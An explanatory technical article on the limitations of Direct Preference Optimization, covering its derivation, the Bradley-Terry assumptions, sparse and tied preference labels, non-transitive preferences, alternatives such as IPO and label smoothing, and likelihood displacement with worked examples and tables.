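# Limitations of DPO under sparse preference data and non-transitive preferences

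## How DPO learns from pairwise comparisons

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. Each training example holds a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a numerical score. They then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, and the language model has to generate new responses throughout this step. DPO replaces both steps with supervised training on a fixed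 set of comparisons. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, list Llama 3 and OLMo among the larger projects that adopted it.

DPO has trouble with sparse preference data and with non-transitive preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Both problems come from how Rafailov and colleagues derived the training loss.

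### The data and the Bradley-Terry model

Each example $(x, y_w, y_l)$ consists of a prompt, a winning response and a losing one. For dialogue, the original DPO experiments used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains about 170,000 conversations, each ending in two candidate replies and one label.

Comparisons are popular because they are easy to give. A rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, and still pick the better of two with confidence. But the labels are still judgements, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries from two systems of similar quality, the annotators agreed with each other 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 87% when one system was much worse.

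*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the probability that A beats B as the share of all people who prefer A, which is the pooled preference. It therefore makes sense to treat a label as the answer of one person chosen at random.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, ties these probabilities to scores. Every response has a score r, and

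$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The score difference equals the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is that probability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from an equivalent form in which each item has a positive strength $e^{r}$, so a response of strength 4 beats one of strength 1 four times in five. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on score differences.

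*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of sufficient conditions for the Bradley-Terry model to describe annotators' choices. Each response has a single fixed value. Each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt and pair. The model therefore allows annotators to disagree, provided that their judgments vary around one shared scale.

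### From a reward to a loss

The derivation begins with the goal of RLHF. Write π for the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, the fixed model from which training starts. The reference policy is normally a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. The goal is to maximise

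$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto one high-reward answer. A larger β strengthens the penalty.

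This problem has an exact solution. Rearranging the objective turns it into −β times the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a constant, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals that distribution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible for text, so the formula is of little direct use.

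Rafailov and colleagues instead solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\right].$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is an expression for the preference probability in terms of two policies. Putting the trainable policy in place of π* and applying maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

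$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\right], \qquad s(y) = \beta\left[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\right].$$

Here s(y) is the implicit score of a response, also called the implicit reward. It equals β times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. The score is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative if less likely. The margin is the winner's implicit score minus the loser's, so DPO is logistic regression in which the margin predicts the label.

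A small case makes the quantities concrete. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, that the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.4 and B 0.6, and that 80% of a large group of annotators prefer A. The log-odds are log 4, or about 1.386, and this is the margin that DPO should reach. The policy that produces it depends heavily on β:

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Implicit score of A | Implicit score of B | Margin |
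|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0.598 | −0.788 | 1.386 |
| 0.5 | 0.914 | 0.086 | 0.413 | −0.973 | 1.386 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999986 | 0.0000014 | 0.092 | −1.295 | 1.386 |

At β = 0.1, the default in the original experiments, a four-to-one preference all but eliminates B. The change is less drastic than it looks for real text, because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, the word fragments that make up a response. A total shift of 14 over 200 tokens averages 0.07 per token.

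Training stops at a margin of 1.386 because the gradients from the two sets of labels cancel there. Each labelled pair's gradient is weighted by the probability that the current margin gives to the opposite label. At 1.386, the 80% of labels that favour A have weight 0.2 and the 20% that favour B have weight 0.8, so each set contributes 0.16 in opposite directions. If every label favoured A, nothing would offset their gradient, and no finite margin would be large enough to stop training.

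The KL penalty no longer appears as a separate term in the DPO loss, and only β and the reference probabilities inside the margin remain of it. Measuring the divergence requires responses sampled from the current policy, as *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out, and DPO samples none. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the constraint as holding at the optimal solution but not acting on the policy during training.

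### What the derivation takes for granted

Azar and colleagues restate that DPO and RLHF share the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward function is the true optimum of the reward-model loss. In practice, this means assuming that preferences are differences between scores and that the labels are sufficient to estimate those differences. If the first assumption holds, the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as the dataset grows, but they may be far off with a finite dataset.

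Changing variables from reward to policy loses no generality by itself. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every set of score differences corresponds to exactly one policy, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability. But the proof assumes the policy can be any distribution, and a neural network with shared parameters can represent only some of them.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example in which DPO lowers the probability of the best response. Three responses have true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single adjustable parameter, so raising the probability of the first response necessarily lowers that of the second. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. Because the first has the higher reward of the two, DPO raises its probability, and the second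 response, the best of the three, becomes less likely. The policy's average reward ends up below that of the reference policy. The example assumes unlimited labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly and a large β, the regime their analysis covers. It is a constructed case, but it shows that the mix of pairs in a dataset can matter even when no single comparison is in doubt.

### Four ways for data to be thin

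The second assumption, that the labels are sufficient, can fail in several ways. A dataset may be rich in one respect but very poor in another.

Preference data can be sparse in the number of labels per pair. Fisch and colleagues expect practical datasets to contain one annotation per pair, or at most a few. A single label can only record a preference as 0% or 100%, so it could not show the 80% in the example above.

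Preference data can also be sparse in the number of pairs per prompt. In preference training, each response typically appears in one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, has much denser data, to which analysts also fit Bradley-Terry scores. Sun and colleagues cite 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons there, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. In the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 film-review openings and used all six pairs, labeled by a sentiment classifier. Their dialogue task had only one pair per conversation.

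DPO can train on one pair per prompt because the network generalises, inferring each response's score from features it shares with other responses. For a simple kind of reward model, Sun and colleagues proved that the error in predicted preferences shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate, if the true score varies smoothly with those features. The theorem does not cover DPO policies, though they also rely on shared features. The number and variety of prompts therefore matter separately from the number of labels, so a hundred more labels on existing cooking questions will do little to improve answers about tax law.

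Coverage also matters, meaning how well the compared responses include those that the trained policy may produce. Song and colleagues measure it by the largest ratio between the probability that a policy gives to a response and the probability that the data-collecting model gave to it. If the policy produces an answer 20% of the time and the data-collecting model produced it once in 10,000, the ratio is 2,000, and the labels probably contain almost no information about that answer. Global coverage means that the ratio stays below some bound for every possible policy. Local coverage requires this only of policies near the reference policy, a weaker condition that suffices for online RLHF but not, according to their proof, for DPO. Developers who reuse public datasets start at a disadvantage because another model wrote the responses. Rafailov and colleagues did not know which model wrote those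 in the Helpful and Harmless set.

### Transitivity, for one person and for many

The first assumption, that preferences are score differences, implies that responses can be ranked in a single order, because scores are numbers. If no such order exists, more data cannot correct the error.

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. For pooled preferences the condition concerns majorities: if more than half of all annotators prefer A to B, and more than half prefer B to C, then more than half must prefer A to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model this always holds, because a response wins a majority exactly when its score is higher. (Transitivity alone does not guarantee that Bradley-Terry scores exist, since the sizes of the majorities have to fit as well.)

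Transitive individuals do not add up to a transitive group. Take three annotators who read three answers to a medical question. The first cares most about accuracy, the second about brevity and the third about tone, and they rank the answers as follows:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

Suppose three annotators compare answers A, B and C, one judging by accuracy, one by tone and one by brevity. Each annotator is consistent. The accuracy and tone annotators prefer A to B, the accuracy and brevity annotators prefer B to C, and the brevity and tone annotators prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle that no scores can reproduce, because A's score would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's. One person can produce the same cycle by choosing whichever answer wins on two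 of the three criteria. Raheja and Pochhi likewise trace intransitive human preferences to different attributes deciding different comparisons.

DPO cannot distinguish three people with opposed priorities from a single population whose judgements scatter around a common score, because a training example does not record who gave the label. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) observes that conventional DPO methods treat annotators as if they all had the same preferences.

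Sparse data can hide the cycle. Detecting a cycle among three responses requires comparing all three pairs, and a dataset with one pair per prompt never includes all three. If the medical question comes with only A and B, and the annotator is the one who cares about accuracy, the dataset contains a single label preferring A, which is consistent with an ordinary ranking.

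## Why a single label per pair pushes DPO too far

With a single label per pair, DPO pushes the margin too far even when preferences fit a ranking perfectly. In the earlier example, where 80% of annotators prefer A to B, the labels for B kept the margin from growing past 1.386. A dataset with only one label for the pair has no opposing label to limit the margin.

Azar and colleagues argue that DPO overfits when each pair has only one label. If the label for responses A and B favours A, the Bradley-Terry model can match the apparent 100% preference only with an infinite difference in scores, and the resulting policy gives B zero probability. Changing β does not help. The formula for the optimal policy divides the score difference by β, and an infinite difference stays infinite, so training with β at 100 leads in the end to the same policy as training with β at 0.01.

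### How often labels look unanimous

If a share p of annotators prefers A and n of them label the pair independently, they all agree with probability $p^n + (1-p)^n$. For p = 0.8 this gives:

| Labels per pair | All labels agree | All labels favour B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | 52% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.00001% |

If annotators prefer one response in each pair 80% of the time, a single label per pair makes every preference look certain, and one in five labels favors the less preferred response. Even with five labels per pair, about a third of pairs would still look certain because all five labels would agree.

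An 80% preference is also realistic. Two annotators drawn at random would agree on such a pair 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), close to the 65% that Rafailov and colleagues measured for summaries of similar quality.

Overshooting raises the expected loss on new labels. Before training, the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693 per label. If the margin moves in the right direction, the loss falls to 0.500 at a margin of 1.386, then rises again. Past a margin of about 3.3, the policy predicts new labels worse than it did before training.

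### A proof for separate pairs

Fisch and colleagues proved a version of this for whole datasets, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for each response. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum only as the margin on every training pair goes to infinity. This holds for any β above zero, though β can slow the approach. The result constrains only the ratio between winner and loser, so the winner's own probability may also fall, with the lost probability going to responses outside the dataset.

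Comparing a response more than once does not necessarily keep its margins finite. For a single prompt with one free parameter per response, all the margins stay finite only if, however the responses are split into two groups, each group has at least one recorded win over the other. A response that has never lost or never won breaks this condition.

Azar and colleagues demonstrated both cases on bandit problems, here a choice among three responses with no prompt. In one dataset, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, with one label per pair. DPO gave A a probability of essentially 1 at every β they tried. In another dataset, one response never wins, and DPO drove its probability to zero, also at every β. They expect this second case to be much more common in real data, because a small dataset drawn from a huge space of responses will contain many that appear once and lose.

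### How far this carries over to language models

The bandit experiments trained for 18,000 steps on batches of nine comparisons, so each of the three comparisons came up about 54,000 times. Language models are trained for only a few passes over their preference data. This difference matters because a margin grows more slowly as it gets larger. The weight on a pair's gradient falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Under plain gradient descent with a free parameter per response, training ten times longer adds only about 2.3 to a margin that is already large.

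Shared parameters can also limit margins. Suppose 100 prompts each come with a short answer and a long one, and 80 of the labels favour the short answer. A model whose only input was length would have to give all 100 pairs the same margin, and that margin would settle at 1.386, as it would for a single pair with 100 labels split 80 to 20. A large network can distinguish the prompts, so it could fit each label separately. Fisch and colleagues consider their assumptions more realistic than they look because a policy may have billions of parameters and far fewer training pairs. But a short training run may not memorise the labels, even if the network has enough parameters to do so.

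Some of the most direct evidence comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Chinese-to-English translation. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two with the closest scores formed a near-tied pair, with the higher-scoring one labeled the winner.

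When DPO was trained on both clear and near-tied pairs, the margins on the clear pairs grew, but those on the near-tied pairs barely changed during the full pass over the data. A policy with one free parameter per response would have fitted both. The labels on near-tied pairs were close to noise, and the network did not memorise them in that pass. This result is encouraging for DPO, at least for short training runs.

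The model trained on clear pairs alone gave much more extreme preference probabilities. On new sentences with β = 0.1, its average margin for clear pairs was 8.2, which corresponds to a preference probability of 99.97%. That is reasonable for the best and worst of 32 translations, but the model also gave most near-tied pairs a probability close to 0 or 1. So generalisation can prevent a model from memorising noise, but it can also spread overconfidence to pairs the model never saw.

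These results also qualify the theoretical claim that β has no effect, which is about where training would end if it never stopped. Over a training run of normal length, a larger β did keep the policy closer to the reference policy. The average margin on clear pairs was 8.2 at β = 0.1 and 10.0 at β = 1, but the margin is multiplied by β. Dividing by β shows that the log of the probability ratio changed by 82 in the first case and 10 in the second. The best value of β depends partly on how reliable the labels are.

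However, early stopping ends training at the same point for every pair. Fisch and colleagues analysed a simplified policy that depends only on how often each word occurs, and found that the preferred response's probability falls faster when the two responses are similar. A single stopping point may therefore come too late for pairs with similar responses and too early for the others.

### Giving the margin a finite target

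Azar and colleagues proposed changing the objective. They showed that, when the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both maximise the average log-odds of beating an alternative response, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.33% adds as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 60%.

Their method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), uses the preference probability in place of its log-odds, and a probability cannot exceed 1. The reward of a response becomes its Borda score B(y), the average probability that people prefer it to an alternative drawn from a given distribution. The optimal policy then satisfies

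$$h(y,y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} = \frac{B(y)-B(y')}{\tau},$$

where τ plays the role of β. Since both Borda scores lie between 0 and 1, h is finite for any τ above zero.

The training loss needs only labels. Each labelled pair enters it twice. With the winner listed first, the target for h is 1/τ, and with the loser listed first, the target is 0. Swapping the order only flips the sign of h, so the two squared errors are $(h - 1/\tau)^2$ and $h^2$, where h now compares the winner with the loser. Their sum is smallest halfway between the targets, which gives

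$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right].$$

IPO's target is finite, but a small τ can still put it far from the reference policy. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and a single label preferring A, IPO gives A a probability of 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. In the bandit experiment where DPO gave A all the probability, IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large.

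There are simpler ways to get a finite target. Label smoothing, a standard technique for training classifiers, treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε rather than with certainty:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

Here m is the margin. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(m) = 1 − ε, so the best margin is log((1−ε)/ε), or 2.197 for ε = 0.1. Because this margin is finite, β again affects the change in the log probability ratio, which is 2.197/β.

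Soft labels weight the loss by the annotators' votes. If four of five annotators prefer A, the loss puts weight 0.8 on A winning and 0.2 on B winning, and the best margin is 1.386. But the votes only estimate the true preference, and about a third of pairs with a true preference of 80% will still get five identical votes. One fix is to add an imaginary vote for each side. A single real vote then becomes two out of three, and five unanimous votes become six out of seven, with target margins of 0.693 and 1.792. The target for a unanimous pair therefore grows with the number of votes, which it does not do under IPO or label smoothing.

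The next table compares each method's target margin on a pair with a true preference of 80%. For IPO, the margin is τ times h.

| Method | One label, for A | Very many labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | No finite value | 1.386 |
| DPO with label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.197 | 1.046 |
| DPO with one imaginary vote per side | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| IPO | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Label smoothing is a disadvantage when data are plentiful, because it keeps discounting labels that the model could have averaged correctly without it. None of these methods can detect that a single label is wrong. If the one annotator happened to prefer B, each method trains the model toward the same margin in B's favor. The methods can at most limit the damage, and correcting the error depends on similar pairs elsewhere in the dataset.

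IPO has problems too. Fisch and colleagues found that adding evidence for a response can lower the probability IPO gives it. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. At τ = 1 with a uniform reference policy, IPO gives A a probability of 51%. Adding a third label, in which A beats C, lowers this to 45%. The first two labels imply a log-probability gap of 1 between A and C, but the third sets a target of 0.5, so the squared loss pulls A and C closer together.

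Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, raise a different objection, that IPO limits the ratio between the probabilities of two responses but not how far each probability moves from the reference policy. Multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves h unchanged, so neither the IPO loss nor the DPO loss changes.

### Whether a separate reward model helps

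RLHF trains its reward model on the same labels with the same logistic loss, so the best-fitting rewards are infinite there too. Azar and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO share an optimal policy whenever the reward loss has a finite minimum, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model fits. Yet they suspect that RLHF is less exposed in practice, because developers regularise reward models. This keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit. The explanation is plausible, but Azar and colleagues did not test it, and it depends on how developers train reward models rather than on any difference between the two objectives.

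Fisch and colleagues partly tested this. Their method, reward model distillation, trains a reward model on the comparisons, then trains the policy so that differences between its implicit scores match differences between the rewards. They compared it with DPO and IPO on summaries of Reddit posts. A separate "oracle" reward model labelled all the pairs and later graded the results. From these labels they built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20% to 80% of the time, depending on the set.

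When the longer summary won at most half the comparisons, every version of distillation scored significantly higher than both DPO and IPO. The simplest version also beat both when the longer summary won more than 60% of the time. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain this, because Fisch and colleagues tried seven values each of β for DPO and τ for IPO. So IPO's finite target did not make it match a method with an explicit reward model.

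Distillation's advantage over DPO nearly disappeared on ordinary data. With Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and an LLM judge (a language model that compares responses in place of a person), distillation beat the starting model 65.6% of the time and DPO beat it 64.2% of the time. Head to head, each won 48.2% of comparisons and the rest were ties. A version of distillation that used several reward models did slightly better, winning 49.7% of comparisons to DPO's 46.9%. The gains were larger in the summarisation test, but a single oracle produced every label there, so annotators could not disagree. That test is therefore better evidence about skewed datasets than about single labels that make an 80% preference look certain.

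### Pairs with no clear winner

The gap between the label and the true preference is widest when two responses are equally good. If annotators would split evenly, the correct margin is zero, but training on a single label pushes the learned margin away from zero in a random direction.

Such pairs are common. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found identical scores in 17.0% of the 383,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset in which GPT-4 scored the responses. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) also puts the share at about 17%. In a widely used version that keeps one winner and one loser per prompt, *TODO* still found identical scores in 12.1% of pairs. One example asks what activity Ninette de Valois was professionally involved in. Both answers describe her as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet, and both scored 8.5, but the dataset records one as the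 winner. Equal scores from a language model do not prove that people would be evenly split, since the scores are coarse. But people also declare many ties when they have the option, and *TODO* counted ties in 29.4% of a set of Chatbot Arena conversations.

Many developers discard these pairs. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers dropped pairs with similar responses before DPO training. In their experiments, adding near-tied pairs made DPO worse at both translation and summarisation, which supports filtering if task performance is the only goal. But the added pairs also kept the policy closer to the reference policy. At β = 0.1, they reduced the average margin on new clear pairs from 8.2 to 2.4. Filtering therefore makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes data that would have kept the margins smaller.

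A third option is to model ties explicitly. Chen et al. and Guo et al. both use Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model, in which a judge declares a tie unless the difference between two responses exceeds a threshold α. A wins with probability σ(m − α), B wins with probability σ(−m − α), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With α = log 3, two equal responses tie half the time. Training on a labelled tie pulls the margin m towards zero.

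In the translation and summarisation experiments, Chen and colleagues used this loss to add the near-tied pairs without losing performance, and the policy stayed closer to the reference policy than with DPO on clear pairs alone. The standard deviation of margins on new near-tied pairs was 1.3, compared with 13.2 for DPO trained on clear pairs.

Guo and colleagues, who developed the tie-aware method TODO, report more mixed results. They trained two models on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with different shares of ties and tested them on MT Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo scored their answers to open-ended questions out of 10.

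| Share of ties | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, TODO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO scored higher than DPO in seven of the eight comparisons. But on Mistral its lead was largest when the data contained no ties, so better handling of ties cannot explain that lead. TODO's score on Mistral also fell more than DPO's as the share of ties rose. Part of the decline may have come from the experiment's design, which kept the total at 20,000 pairs, so each added tie replaced a clear comparison.

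Modelling ties also doesn't fix the problem for pairs labelled as a clear win. Their loss, −log σ(m − α), keeps falling as the margin m grows. If people prefer A 80% of the time but the pair has only one label, for A, no finite margin minimises the loss, and the threshold α pushes the margin up slightly harder than DPO does.

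## Where probability goes when the data cover few responses

DPO can reduce its loss while making the preferred response less likely. The loss on a pair depends only on how the policy's probability ratio between the two responses compares with the reference policy's ratio. If the preferred response's probability falls by half and the rejected response's falls by nine tenths, the ratio grows fivefold and the loss goes down. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the probability removed from the pair goes to other responses, and the loss on that pair is the same whether those responses are good or bad.

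### A four-response example

Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg and the policy can give only four responses. A has correct instructions and one friendly phrase. B has the same instructions without the phrase. C has wrong instructions and no friendly phrase. D has three friendly phrases and no instructions. The dataset contains one comparison, in which A beats B.

Suppose also that the policy has one adjustable parameter, θ. Each friendly phrase multiplies a response's reference probability by $e^{\theta}$, and the four results are then rescaled to sum to 1. With β = 1 the margin between A and B is simply θ, so training pushes θ up:

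| θ | A | B | C | D | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.460 | 0.279 | 0.105 | 0.156 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 0.412 | 0.151 | 0.057 | 0.380 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.852 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.979 | 0.049 |

A's probability rises slightly at first and then falls to nearly zero, while the training loss falls throughout. D ends up with 98% of the probability although it appears in none of the comparisons. It gains because it has more of the one feature that separated A from B. A new comparison in which A beat D would pull θ back down, but training on a fixed dataset never adds one.

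### What the loss permits

Fisch and colleagues extended their result on separate pairs by working out exactly which policies minimise the DPO loss when the reference policy gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Under their Corollary 1, in the limit, all the probability must be on responses that never lost a comparison, and every winner must keep a probability above zero.

The responses that never lost include the winners and every response outside the dataset. With 10,000 training pairs, the loss could be at its minimum even if the winners shared a total probability of one in a billion and the rest went to gibberish outside the dataset.

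The corollary describes where the minimum is but not where training goes. If each response has its own parameter and the data contain a single pair, gradient descent raises A's parameter, lowers B's and leaves the others unchanged, so A's probability rises at every step. The egg example went wrong because A and D shared a parameter.

The word-count policy that Fisch and colleagues analysed does share parameters. If it trains on "very good film" beating "quite good film", probability moves towards "very very very", because "very" is the word whose count differs most in the winner's favour. Fisch and colleagues proved that an upper bound on the winner's probability falls with each training step. The probability itself may rise for a while, as A's did in the table, before the falling bound forces it down. A real language model takes word order into account and is unlikely to fail this crudely,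 but it also learns from each pair which features to favour.

### Experiments on falling probabilities

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a decrease in the log-probabilities of preferred responses while the training loss steadily falls. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite. A fall in the preferred response's probability is therefore not a failure in itself, since a policy that rephrases a good answer will give the original wording less probability.

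In that paper's experiments, displacement could be catastrophic even when a model trained on one prompt and each response was a single token. The results average ten runs with different prompts.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, trace the problem to an imbalance between gradients. The derivative of the loss with respect to the loser's probability is $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$ times as large as the derivative with respect to the winner's. If the winner has probability 0.2 and the loser 0.001, the factor is 200. They argue that as the loser's probability approaches zero, training does little except lower it further.

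This argument depends on the units. A change of 0.001 in probability is the loser's entire probability but hardly affects the winner's. In log-probabilities, the two gradients are equal and opposite throughout training, so the imbalance cannot by itself explain why the winner falls. They also argue that the two responses often share tokens and patterns, so pushing one down lowers the other. This is more convincing, but it cannot be the whole explanation because two different one-token responses share no tokens.

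Yan and colleagues tested their account in a small simulation using a three-layer network that chose among 10 responses to each of 4 prompts. Four of the responses were winners, four were losers and two appeared in no comparison. The network initially assigned a probability of 0.12 to each of the eight compared responses. The winners' probability rose early in training and later declined, while the two unseen responses gained probability.

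Yan and colleagues also varied the starting probability of the responses, using 0.12 to imitate the policy's own responses and 0.02 to imitate those from another source. The effect was relatively mild when winners and losers both started at 0.12, and the best response then peaked at a probability of about 0.6. This suggests that public datasets written by other models carry more risk. But the simulation was designed to amplify the effect, and it ran for up to 2,000 passes over the data, far more than a language model gets.

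### How much the data must cover

Whether displacement does harm depends on how well the policy's implicit scores extend to responses outside the data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure this with a coverage coefficient. Let $\pi_{\text{data}}$ be the model that produced the compared responses. For a policy π,

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y|x)}\right],$$

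averaged over prompts. Song and colleagues used the largest value of this ratio, and here it is the average under π. If the reference policy produced the data in the egg example, the coefficient is 1 for the reference policy itself, 2.5 for a policy that always answers A and 20 for one that always answers D.

The coefficient limits how much an error can grow. Huang and colleagues proved that if the estimated reward differences are off by a typical amount ε on responses drawn from the data distribution, the average error on π's responses is at most about $\sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\varepsilon$. For the policy that always answers D, the error could therefore be up to about 4.5 times as large as on the data.

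Now compare the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with some good policy $\pi^*$. Leaving the penalty aside, training chose $\hat\pi$ because its estimated reward was at least as high. If $\hat\pi$ is actually worse, the estimates must have been too high for $\hat\pi$, too low for $\pi^*$, or both. The shortfall is therefore at most the sum of the two errors, roughly

$$\left(\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}} + \sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\right)\varepsilon.$$

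The first term is small if the data cover the good policy. The second is harder to control because nobody knows in advance which policy training will produce, and that policy's reward tends to be overestimated. A guarantee for DPO therefore requires the coefficient to be bounded for every policy the network can represent. This condition, called all-policy concentrability, is the counterpart of Song and colleagues' global coverage. It is unrealistic for text because some policies will favour answers that the data-collecting model would almost never write.

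A pessimistic method subtracts from each policy's estimated reward a penalty large enough to offset the possible error. The second term then largely cancels, and the remainder depends only on how well the data cover $\pi^*$ (single-policy concentrability). Such a method can guarantee performance close to that of any policy the data cover well, even if other responses are missing from the data.

DPO's derivation already includes a penalty, the KL divergence from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues argue that it is too weak for this purpose.

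### A case where the KL penalty fails

The counterexample has one prompt and four responses. S is a safe answer with a true reward of 0.5. R1 and R2 are rare answers with true rewards of 1 and 0. F is a filler answer with a reward of 0. With n comparisons in the dataset, the reference policy gives S probability 1/2, R1 and R2 probability 1/(2n) each, and F the remainder.

The policy can represent only the true set of rewards and a second set that swaps the rewards of R1 and R2, so that R2 appears to be the best answer. With n = 100, about 13% of datasets contain neither rare response. In those datasets, the two sets of rewards fit the labels equally well, and the construction assumes that training settles on the wrong one.

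Nobody could find R1 from such data, but a sensible method should still identify S as a safe choice, since S appears in most of the comparisons and usually wins against F. The next table shows the policies for n = 100, including the one from χPO, the method Huang and colleagues propose.

| Policy | S | R1 | R2 | F | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49.0% | 0.26 |
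| DPO, β = 0.1 | 40.1% | under 0.1% | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.20 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 83.1% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 0.42 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 93.4% | under 0.1% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 0.47 |

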